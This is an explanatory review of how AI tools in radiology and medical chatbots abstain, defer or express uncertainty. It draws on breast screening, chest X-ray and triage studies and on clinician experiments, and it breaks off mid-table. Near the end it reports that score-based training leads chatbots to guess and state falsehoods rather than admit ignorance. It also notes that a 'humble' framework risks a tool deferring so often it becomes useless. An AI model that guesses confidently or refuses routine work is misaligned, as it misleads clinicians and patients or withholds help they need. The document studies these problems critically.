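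The share of scans in each group can change even if the AI tool doesn't. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software altered the images. The AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly 50% of studies, until the site recalibrated the threshold. A department with enough staff to review one case in six can't suddenly review half of them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites also needed a new threshold after the data shifted.

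### Decision referral in breast screening

In *decision referral*, the tool labels only the scans it classifies with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Radiologists have used this approach on real patients, unlike CoDoC, which has the same aim. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either saw something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

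The software, Vara MG, scores how suspicious each scan looks. It tags the least suspicious as "normal" in the worklist, and it did so for 56.7% of the women. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepares an alert called a safety net, which stays hidden while the radiologist reads the scan. If the radiologist marks the scan as unsuspicious, the alert appears and highlights the suspect area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. The remaining scans, about two in five, get no prediction. Scans with a hidden alert also lack a "normal" tag, so an untagged scan may be either uncertain or highly suspicious.

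Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so the study was not randomized. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronized zoom. This put too many easy scans in the AI group, so Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with one that adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read the scan. The new analysis gave most weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group.

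| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and its recall rate was about the same. The detection rate was higher with or without the adjustment, but the adjustment reversed the recall result, so the claim that recalls didn't rise depends more on the method being sound. A placebo analysis that should have found no effect gave a difference of only 0.8%, which supports the method, although the interval was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%).

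More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need. Only later follow-up can show whether fewer women develop cancer between screening rounds. Some authors worked for Vara, the software's maker.

The safety net has clearer results. In the AI group, the software prepared 3,959 alerts and displayed 2,233 of them, each after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the group's cancers. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers without the alerts, though Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

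### Whether a "normal" tag biases the reader

Radiologists in PRAIM still read every tagged scan, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a prediction. Easy scans take less time to read, so speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias". They present this as a possible benefit, because a radiologist who trusts the tag will recall fewer healthy women, but the same trust could lead the radiologist to overlook a cancer.

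The software also computed tags for the control group, so the study's counts allow a rough check of the objection. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000), which fits the objection. But they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group, 12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8, which doesn't fit it. Neither comparison adjusts for who chose the AI viewer, and a few more or fewer cancers would change the first one.

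A department could reduce the risk by hiding the tag until the radiologist has given an opinion, as Vara does with its alerts, but it would then lose most of the time saved.

### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

Some chest X-ray tools report the X-rays they judge normal without a radiologist ever seeing them, and the rest go to the usual worklist. The main argument for this is a shortage of staff. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

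*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. The percentages below come from its counts.

| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal among those cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
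| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33.3% |
| Mixed patients, England | 993 | 39.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

A buyer needs both of the last two columns because a tool can do well on one and poorly on the other. In India, the tool missed a third of abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal because abnormal X-rays were rare. The Danish tool missed under 1% of abnormal X-rays, yet 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal because most patients at those hospitals had abnormal X-rays.

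The Moscow result comes from the reviewers' own study and includes no false alarms. The most likely explanation is that an X-ray was counted as abnormal whenever the tool held it back. The review's average coverage of 42.3% is also unreliable. Vasilev and colleagues call it weighted, but it is the plain mean of 12 datasets, and for Denmark it uses the share of normal X-rays cleared instead of the share of all X-rays cleared.

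In the Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the tool cleared 28.0% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. Some of that gap may be due to findings the radiologists saw but didn't consider worth mentioning.

Some missed findings also matter more than others. In a later Danish study led by Louis Plesner, the AI made critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for radiologists, according to the medical news site HCPLive. Plesner attributed the difference to what radiologists know about the patient's situation, and concluded that an autonomous tool has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. He told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that, with a suitable threshold, the tool could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays with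 fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. He wants a prospective test before hospitals adopt it widely.

#### Where it is allowed

ChestLink has a class IIb CE mark in Europe for autonomous chest X-ray analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes its use in Kaunas for preventive checkups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Most people at these checkups are healthy, so the tool can clear many of the X-rays.

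A CE mark doesn't allow a tool to report scans autonomously in every country. UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". Vasilev and colleagues, by contrast, consider the technology ready for clinical use, although they rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias and only two were prospective.

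In the United States, recent products assist a physician instead. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect highlights findings for the doctor to review (AuntMinnie, *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*). Aidoc's First Read, a broader chest X-ray tool, had an FDA breakthrough designation in June 2026 but no clearance (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

#### Defining and checking "normal"

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. One definition excludes any chronic change or anatomical variation. A looser category, "unremarkable", admits minor findings, which lets an AI tool clear more X-rays. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to set the definition before anyone uses such a tool, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used in development. Even a correct "normal" result can mislead if nobody considers the patient's symptoms. Nash and colleagues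 give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

Radiologists can't catch the tool's mistakes on cleared X-rays they no longer see. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of these X-rays. The sample has to be large, because if one cleared X-ray in 1,000 contains a missed abnormality, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of including none. Departments would also need a separate route for patients who use their right under data protection law to refuse a fully automated decision.

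### What is left for the radiologist

The table uses PRAIM's figures for the AI group, scaled to 1,000 scans, to show what would happen to a worklist if a department removed the scans tagged normal. "Cancers" means those the program detected, and the hours are for one reader.

| | All scans | Tagged normal | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 594 | 406 |
| Cancers per 1,000 scans | 6.4 | 0.13 | 15.7 |
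| Mean reading time | 50 seconds | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Total reading time | 14.0 hours | 6.4 hours | 7.6 hours |

Removing 59% of the scans would save 46% of the reading time, and a radiologist would see one cancer in every 64 scans instead of one in every 155. If radiologists took 10% longer per scan because the remaining scans were harder, the saving would fall to about 41%. These figures exclude any time the tags had already saved, because PRAIM couldn't measure how long radiologists took without the AI viewer.

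Eisemann and colleagues modeled the same change for the whole program. If no one had read the tagged scans, the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. The tagged scans in the AI group had led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, so most of the recalls were false alarms. However, the researchers assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans as well as before.

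Nash and colleagues warn that a list without easy cases may tire radiologists and lead to more errors. Regularly reading normal images also helps radiologists stay confident in calling a scan normal, a skill trainees still have to learn. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, or mixing some normal X-rays back into the list. Either would use up part of the time saved by removing them.

AI can save less time in hospitals, where fewer scans are normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that AI could identify half of the normal chest X-rays at an acceptable threshold. But only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so the workload would fall by 15%. At a primary care clinic where 47% were normal, the same performance would reduce it by about 24%. These are estimates, and everyday experience with imaging AI has been less favorable.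 In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, 56% of British departments reported that AI had made no difference to their workload, and 37% reported that AI had increased it.

### Emergency triage and the unflagged scan

Radiologists still read every scan when they use an emergency triage tool, but the tool changes the order. If it suspects bleeding in the brain, it moves the scan to the top of the list, and the scans below it wait longer. When a scan isn't flagged, the tool may have analyzed it and found nothing to flag, rejected it, never received it, or not finished analyzing it. Many worklists don't distinguish between these cases.

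Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head CT scans, of which 100 show bleeding, and the tool fails to process 100 scans chosen at random. It analyzes the other 900, detects 81 of the 90 bleeds among them and raises 40 false alarms. Of the 779 analyzed scans it didn't flag, 9 show bleeding, or 1.2%. Of the 100 scans it didn't analyze, 10 show bleeding, or 10%, the same rate as among all 1,000 scans. The absence of a flag should therefore mildly reassure a doctor only if the tool analyzed the scan.

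The Royal College of Radiologists illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. A child with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan at a busy general hospital, whose triage tool isn't approved for children. The radiographer notices the abnormality and might well have phoned someone before the hospital had the tool, but now doesn't alert anyone, assuming the tool will. The scan waits for several hours on a list that mixes adults and children.

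The hospital in the story keeps the tool for adults and automatically moves every child's head CT to the top of the list. This deferral by rule works even if the tool can't recognize that a patient is out of scope. The college also recommends a backup, such as having radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist or check that the tool has prioritized the case. A maximum wait for every unflagged scan would also be sensible, because it covers unforeseen technical failures too.

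The American College of Radiology advises against using triage software for diagnosis unless a practice has made an informed decision to use it "off-label". A department that treats the lack of a flag as a negative finding is already using the software for diagnosis, perhaps without having decided to. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) argues on behalf of the European Society of Radiology that triage tools should be classed as high-risk under the AI Act because they can influence decisions and may put some groups of patients ahead of others.

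### What radiology bodies ask of sites

In its practice parameter, the American College of Radiology (2026) recommends that sites set up a governance group that includes a radiologist, keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each one on local data against criteria fixed in advance, and define when to stop using it. The parameter is educational and doesn't set a legal standard of care. A formal accreditation program may follow, with approval expected in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. The parameter's requests to manufacturers are the most relevant to abstention, but they are voluntary, and the request for confidence scores applies only "when allowable through regulation". A hospital that wants to see which scans a tool rejected and why should put this in the purchase contract.

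Since October 2024, UK law has required an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other scans using ionizing radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists says each department should also name a person responsible for monitoring. Departments should check whether a tool is processing all the relevant scans, obtain its failure rates from the vendor and track how often it disagrees with radiologists. For example, if disagreement about collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, a department could review the affected cases.

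*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Society of Radiology, presents the 12 recommendations that reached agreement in a vote by 14 experts. It recommends that vendors state a tool's baseline accuracy with confidence intervals and review its performance with users every 6 to 12 months. It also recommends that hospitals collect data through an organized system instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it. The confidence intervals, like those in the FDA's draft, describe the tool's average accuracy, not its confidence in the result for any one patient.

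The European Society of Breast Imaging regards AI as an optional aid whose findings radiologists may always overrule (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026, *ESR Essentials*). A radiologist has to see the scan, however, to overrule a finding. Kotter and colleagues warn that heavy workloads encourage overreliance on AI, and they call for research on how much mental load people can handle while still overseeing a tool effectively.

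The British failure rate comes closest to measuring abstention, but a scan the tool failed to process is different from one it processed with an uncertain result. A site should log the two separately, by scanner and age group, and record how long each scan waited for a radiologist.

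## How clinicians react when a tool abstains or shows doubt

Passing uncertain cases to a person is safe only if that person judges them at least as well as they would have without the tool. Clinicians say they want tools to admit doubt, but few researchers have measured what clinicians decide when a tool does. In the main experiment, clinicians who saw that a tool had abstained made slightly fewer false diagnoses than without AI, but they missed more conditions that patients actually had.

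### What clinicians say they want

In May 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know”?*, a Perspective (opinion article) by Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour. They want AI tools to meet a standard that doctors already face: a new doctor who is unsure about a test result should say so and ask for help. CancerConnect's *When AI Can’t Say “I Don’t Know”*, a summary for patients, lists four requests: that a tool flag missing or conflicting information, admit when a question is outside its area, offer several explanations or plans when no single one is clearly right, and ask for human review when it is not confident.

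Of these, only admitting that a question is out of scope and asking for human review count as abstention. The summary also suggests that health systems track how often a tool expresses uncertainty and compare this with its accuracy and patients' outcomes. Without that comparison, a tool that expressed doubt about everything would seem to meet the standard.

In *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, builds on the Perspective by proposing that hospitals test whether a model detects missing data, conflicting evidence, out-of-scope questions and low confidence, and then decide who reviews the flagged outputs and how fast. KevinMD's *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), another opinion piece, argues that the tool's message should name the missing fact, such as the patient's kidney function, stage of pregnancy or medication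 history, or say that the situation is too risky for an automated answer.

#### The proposal for "humble" AI

Celi also belongs to an international group that wants developers to build "humble" AI. The group's paper *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant, HECTOR, that reads an older patient's chest X-ray. HECTOR gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points. When a resident disagrees, it highlights the patch of lung where its reading is uncertain and shows that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

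The group's framework, BODHI, sets the tool's behavior by how complex the case is and how much harm a mistake could do.

| | Little harm possible | Severe harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case | Answers with few prompts | Asks a human to oversee the decision |
| Complex case | Looks for more information | Escalates or defers to the clinician |

Under this scheme, a tool can defer a simple case it is confident about because a mistake could kill the patient. In an intensive care unit, where most decisions carry that risk, the tool could defer too often. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues recognize this danger and distinguish useful humility from hesitation that makes a tool useless, but their framework is conceptual and gives no numerical threshold for telling them apart.

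A second paper adds software that checks whether a model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If it does, the tool can pause and request specific tests, ask for more of the patient's history or recommend a specialist, according to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*. In March 2026 the team was still working to introduce the framework to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health.

Arslan and colleagues tested it on 200 written cases with two older OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini included appropriate clarifying questions in 97.3% of its responses, up from 7.8%, and its quality score rose by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 73.5%, but its quality score rose by only 2.2 points. Developers can evidently make a model ask questions, but this doesn't always improve its answers much. The test measured the models' responses, so it can't show whether a clinician would act on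 the questions.

#### Surveys and interviews

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that overreliance on AI, or automation bias, puts patients at risk.

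Their trust depended on how ill the patient was. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% would trust AI, but only 47% would for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Yet when the researchers talked five physicians and advanced practice providers through a case of septic shock, the five were skeptical of AI for routine steps such as the first intravenous fluids and more open to it for complicated decisions later in the treatment. Five people are too few to overturn the survey, but their answers suggest that trust also depends on the decision.

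Eleven clinicians also compared pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred an opt-in version, which let them review the options before choosing, over an opt-out one. Seven wanted a full explanation with a link to the evidence, and eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Each pair differed in several ways at once and everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so Darla and colleagues warn against attributing the preferences to any single feature. Leaving out any mention of AI would be a problem for a tool that abstains, because a message about a missing score makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that software was supposed to produce one.

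None of the statements clinicians rated in the survey described a tool that declines to answer, so the 79% figure supports explaining the answers a tool gives. It is reasonable to infer that clinicians would also want to know why a tool gives no answer, but the survey doesn't show this. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice.

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of about 105 Swedish breast radiologists, of whom 47 replied. They were divided, with 25 saying they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, though each respondent decided what "trust" meant. They also said that more information would help them judge whether to trust a tool. The paper cites earlier literature claiming that clinicians might trust AI more if it abstained above a set level of uncertainty,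 but this claim does not come from the radiologists' answers.

### Why trust is a poor measure

Greater trust helps patients only when the tool is right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in health care. Trust was an explicit outcome in 57 of them, and 41 of those relied at least partly on participants' self-reports. Only 17 observed behavior, such as how often clinicians overrode the tool, and only 6 measured whether trust matched the tool's performance. Strong and colleagues therefore warn against treating higher reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on a tool at the right times.

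Their review also shows that displaying a tool's reasoning or uncertainty can both help and harm. Of 53 studies that prominently featured such displays, 38 reported that they made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too heavily on the tool. These counts total 60, so at least seven studies found both benefits and harms.

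Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that developers commonly explain a model's output with heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced that output. Researchers rarely check whether clinicians understand the maps or adjust their trust appropriately.

### The experiment on abstention

Jabbour and colleagues measured decisions instead of trust. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and gave each nine written cases in an online survey. The cases came from real patients and included the history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately, then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. At least four physicians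 had independently reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of certain scores. Clinicians in the abstention group first had to answer a question about what the message meant. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

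The model made 135 predictions for 45 patients, and 75% were right. The researchers picked out 28 with an average accuracy of 10% and hid only those from the abstention group. That group saw the other 107, which had an average accuracy of 91%. The abstaining version of the tool therefore had a coverage of 79% and a selective error of 9%.

The table covers only decisions about the 28 selected predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

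| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Tool abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |
| False diagnoses among patients without the condition | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Missed diagnoses among patients with the condition | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

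Abstaining instead of showing wrong predictions prevented almost all of the loss in diagnostic accuracy that those predictions caused. But when the tool abstained, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses than they had without AI, or 7 more for every 100 patients with the condition. They also missed 35% more treatments. Abstention did not reduce missed diagnoses compared with showing the wrong predictions. Accuracy improved only because false diagnoses fell from 43% to 21%.

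The tool still seems to have helped overall. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw every score and 86% in the abstention group. Combining these with the hidden predictions, weighted by the size of each set, gives a rough overall accuracy of 77% without AI, 79% with every score shown and 81% with abstention. A hospital would have to weigh that gain against the extra missed diagnoses among the hidden predictions.

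About a quarter of the participants were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who have less medical training than physicians. Wrong predictions cut their accuracy from 72% to 51%, and abstention brought it back up to 66%. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% with wrong predictions and was 63% with abstention. Physicians missed more diagnoses when the tool abstained (48%) than when it gave a wrong prediction (43%). The study was too small to test differences within these groups, so these results are only a reason to check again in a larger study.

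### Why clinicians missed more diagnoses

Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed a check that they understood what it meant. The visible scores may have drawn their attention, so that they thought less readily of a condition whose score was hidden. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and prompted slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the tool abstained, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

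The pattern of errors fits the first two explanations better. If clinicians had reasoned less well, they would probably have made more errors of both kinds, but false diagnoses fell slightly while missed ones rose. A statistic called d′ measures how well people tell ill patients from healthy ones, regardless of how readily they make a diagnosis. Calculated from the rates in the table, it is about 0.89 without AI, 0.91 when the tool abstained and 0.33 when clinicians saw a wrong prediction. These approximate figures suggest that clinicians who saw the abstention message judged patients as well as they did without AI but needed more evidence to make a diagnosis.

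Researchers could test whether the visible scores caused this by hiding all three scores for some patients, so that no score would draw clinicians' attention away from a condition whose score was hidden. If clinicians still missed more diagnoses, the message itself would be the more likely cause. An earlier experiment asked people to look for animals in wildlife photographs. It hid either everything or nothing, and found that abstention reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. But the participants were not making clinical decisions, so the comparison is weak.

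### How far to trust the result

The overlapping confidence intervals in the table do not rule out real differences, because the analysis accounts for repeated decisions by the same clinicians about the same patients. The fall in accuracy from 66% to 56% and the rise in missed treatments were statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not. The researchers compared each AI group with the cases without AI and reported no direct test between the two AI groups, so there is no *p*-value for the recovery from 56% to 64%.

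The study was also small for this question. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 780 independent judgments of patients with the condition to detect a rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% with 80% power. The abstention group made roughly 490 judgments on the selected predictions, and only about half were of patients with the condition. The lack of statistical significance is therefore only weak evidence that the message has no effect on missed diagnoses.

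A more serious weakness is that the cases without AI always came first. The 18% and 35% increases are both measured against those early cases, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to them. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. Those groups missed diagnoses at almost equal rates, 44% and 46%. Clinicians in the abstention group also missed fewer diagnoses in the later cases when they could see the model's scores (20%, compared with 27% without AI). This is evidence against a general rise in missed diagnoses over time, although good predictions could have hidden one. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown whether tiredness or practice had an effect.

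The researchers also chose the abstentions by hand, knowing which predictions were wrong. The abstentions hid about 25 of the model's roughly 35 wrong predictions and only about three correct ones. A real tool has to rely on its own confidence score, which may be much less accurate. The intensive care model's confidence, for example, was often lower when its predictions were correct. The accuracy figures for abstention are therefore closer to a best case. The selected cases were also harder for clinicians working without AI, who were 66% accurate on them and 80% accurate on the others.

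Finally, participants were judging written cases instead of treating real patients. They had to decide from the information on the page, whereas a doctor on a ward could respond to an abstention by ordering a test or calling a colleague. They saw the tool in only six cases, so they had little chance to learn when it abstained. They also faced no risk of a lawsuit, which studies of jurors address separately. The effect could be larger or smaller under real conditions, and only a study in a working hospital can show which.

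### Confidence scores, uncertainty maps and wording

When a tool shows uncertainty but still gives an answer, the clinician has to decide how much to rely on that answer. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display on software that outlines infected tissue in spinal MRI scans. Surgeons can use the outline to plan how much tissue to remove. The software estimates its uncertainty using dropout, then colors the areas where the outline is uncertain.

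Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half with the colored map and half without. With the map, their average trust in the software rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they finished faster. Residents, the least experienced group, benefited most. When the software had obviously failed, the map marked the faulty region 80% of the time.

Duan and colleagues measured trust, time and the physicians' opinion of each outline, but did not report whether physicians corrected more errors or made better surgical plans. They chose equal numbers of good, middling and poor outlines, so a useful map should have raised trust in the good ones and lowered it in the poor ones. An average across all 30 can't show whether that happened.

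The faster reviews are also hard to interpret, because physicians may have saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas but may also have skipped areas the map showed as certain. In a separate test on 50 scans, the software's uncertainty score flagged 84.3% of unreliable outlines at the chosen threshold. A physician who checked only the flagged outlines would miss the rest, about one in six.

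#### When trust follows agreement

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 British radiographers qualified to write reports on X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of arm, shoulder and hand images and gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's heatmap, followed by its verdict of normal or abnormal. Neither display showed how confident the AI was, so the study is about explanations rather than uncertainty.

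The radiographers trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.5 to 0.6 in size for the heatmaps and 0.3 to 0.4 for the verdicts. The radiographers disagreed with the heatmaps for abnormal images 45.8% of the time, and only two said they would change their minds in response to all the feedback. The researchers had no independent diagnosis and treated the radiographers' majority view as correct, so they could not tell whether a radiographer who refused to switch was rejecting a good suggestion or a bad one.

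Clinicians who trust a tool mainly when it agrees with them will rarely use it to catch their own mistakes. The radiographers may have responded this way partly because they had already committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Strong and colleagues recommend encouraging clinicians to reason on their own before they see the AI's suggestion. This may protect them from wrong predictions, but it could also make correct ones less useful. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians saw the scores before deciding, and the mostly correct scores improved their accuracy.

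#### What would count as better decisions

To show that a display improves decisions, researchers have to test how clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect outputs. Strong and colleagues describe one study that did this with recommendations. Clinicians who also received explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This is better evidence than a trust score, though it concerns explanations of answers the tool gave.

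The same approach would work for confidence scores. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%, and its scores are well calibrated. About 5 answers in the first group and 40 in the second are wrong. If clinicians override 20 answers in each group, showing the scores has not changed how they rely on the tool, even if they say they like seeing them. If they override 5 in the first group and 35 in the second, they are at least using the scores, and researchers can then check whether they overrode the right answers.

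There is even less evidence about wording. The preferences for mock alerts come from 11 people and don't show how they would act on the alerts. Jabbour and colleagues tested a single phrase, "the model defers to you", which gives no reason and no instruction except to decide for oneself. Their experiment can't show whether "not enough data to assess pneumonia" would have led to fewer missed diagnoses.

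### Designing the message

The studies support some advice for anyone who designs or buys a tool that abstains, but the evidence that the problem exists is stronger than the evidence that any particular solution works.

The message should give the reason the tool abstained, because clinicians want to understand what a tool is doing and the right next step depends on that reason. The message should also be short, since 91% of the Emory clinicians attached high importance to AI that doesn't disrupt their work. A link could provide the details for those with time to read them.

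Whenever the tool gives no score, it should also display a reminder that a missing score is not a negative finding. The clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment had passed a test on this point and could reread the instructions, but they still missed more diagnoses. Explaining it once during training is therefore probably not enough. Requiring an entry for every condition may not be enough either, because the experiment already made clinicians rate each condition separately.

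When a tool abstains, the next step deserves as much care as the reason given. Yang and Wu note that most research on abstention in medical chatbots covers only whether a model should answer, not what should happen afterwards. If the tool asks for a missing fact, the same clinician keeps the case, but a deferral passes the work to someone else. A deferral should therefore name the person or service taking over and give a time limit, as Monnerat suggests.

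For the patients in the respiratory failure experiment, the messages might look like this. No one has tested these examples.

| Why the tool abstained | Possible message |
|---|---|
| A result is missing | "No pneumonia score: white cell count missing. This is not a negative result. Order the test, or assess pneumonia without the score." |
| The patient is unlike those in the training data | "No pneumonia score: this tool has little data on patients under 25. This is not a negative result. Assess pneumonia without the score." |
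| The model is unsure | "No pneumonia score: the X-ray and laboratory results point in different directions. This is not a negative result. Ask the on-call lung specialist to review within one hour." |

Staff also need training. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier. Those interviewed preferred to learn from a colleague who knew the tool well, and most rejected online courses. Strong and colleagues found that studies with targeted training, including on what uncertainty information means, reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. Jabbour and colleagues think training might also reduce the missed diagnoses they observed, but they did not test this.

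A hospital should test the abstention message with its own staff before relying on it, in line with the FDA's draft advice to evaluate some devices together with their users. A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to work without AI, with every prediction shown, with a bare abstention message, or with a message that gives a reason and a next step. The trial should use the tool's actual abstentions, including some on cases where its prediction would have been right. Researchers should count missed and false diagnoses separately, because the overall accuracy of 64% in the respiratory failure experiment looked almost normal. They should also record whether clinicians took the recommended next step and how long the patient waited for it.

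## Testing whether medical chatbots admit what they do not know

The wording of an abstention message matters only if the tool abstains on the right cases. Developers can check this for a classifier with labeled cases and a threshold, but for a chatbot they first have to write questions for which "I don't know" or "tell me more" is the right reply, because ordinary medical exams contain none. Researchers have built several such tests since 2025, and the chatbots usually answered when they should have asked for more information, declined, or questioned what they had been told.

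### Why chatbots are harder to test than classifiers

A chatbot's reply, unlike a classifier's output, may contain a diagnosis, a dose and a list of warning signs. No single score covers all three, because the diagnosis could be right while the dose is invented.

The missing fact may also be something the patient can supply. Unlike an image classifier, which starts with the whole image, a chatbot can ask how old someone is or what medicines they take. A tester therefore has to judge whether the chatbot should have asked a question instead of answering, then supply the missing fact and see what the chatbot does with it.

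Training makes chatbots less likely to admit what they do not know. Most exams give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. On a question with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained on such scores learns to guess. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that false statements arise partly because ordinary training always rewards giving a response.

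### A test with five kinds of question

A hospital or developer can build a test from ordinary written cases by changing one thing at a time.

| Kind of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
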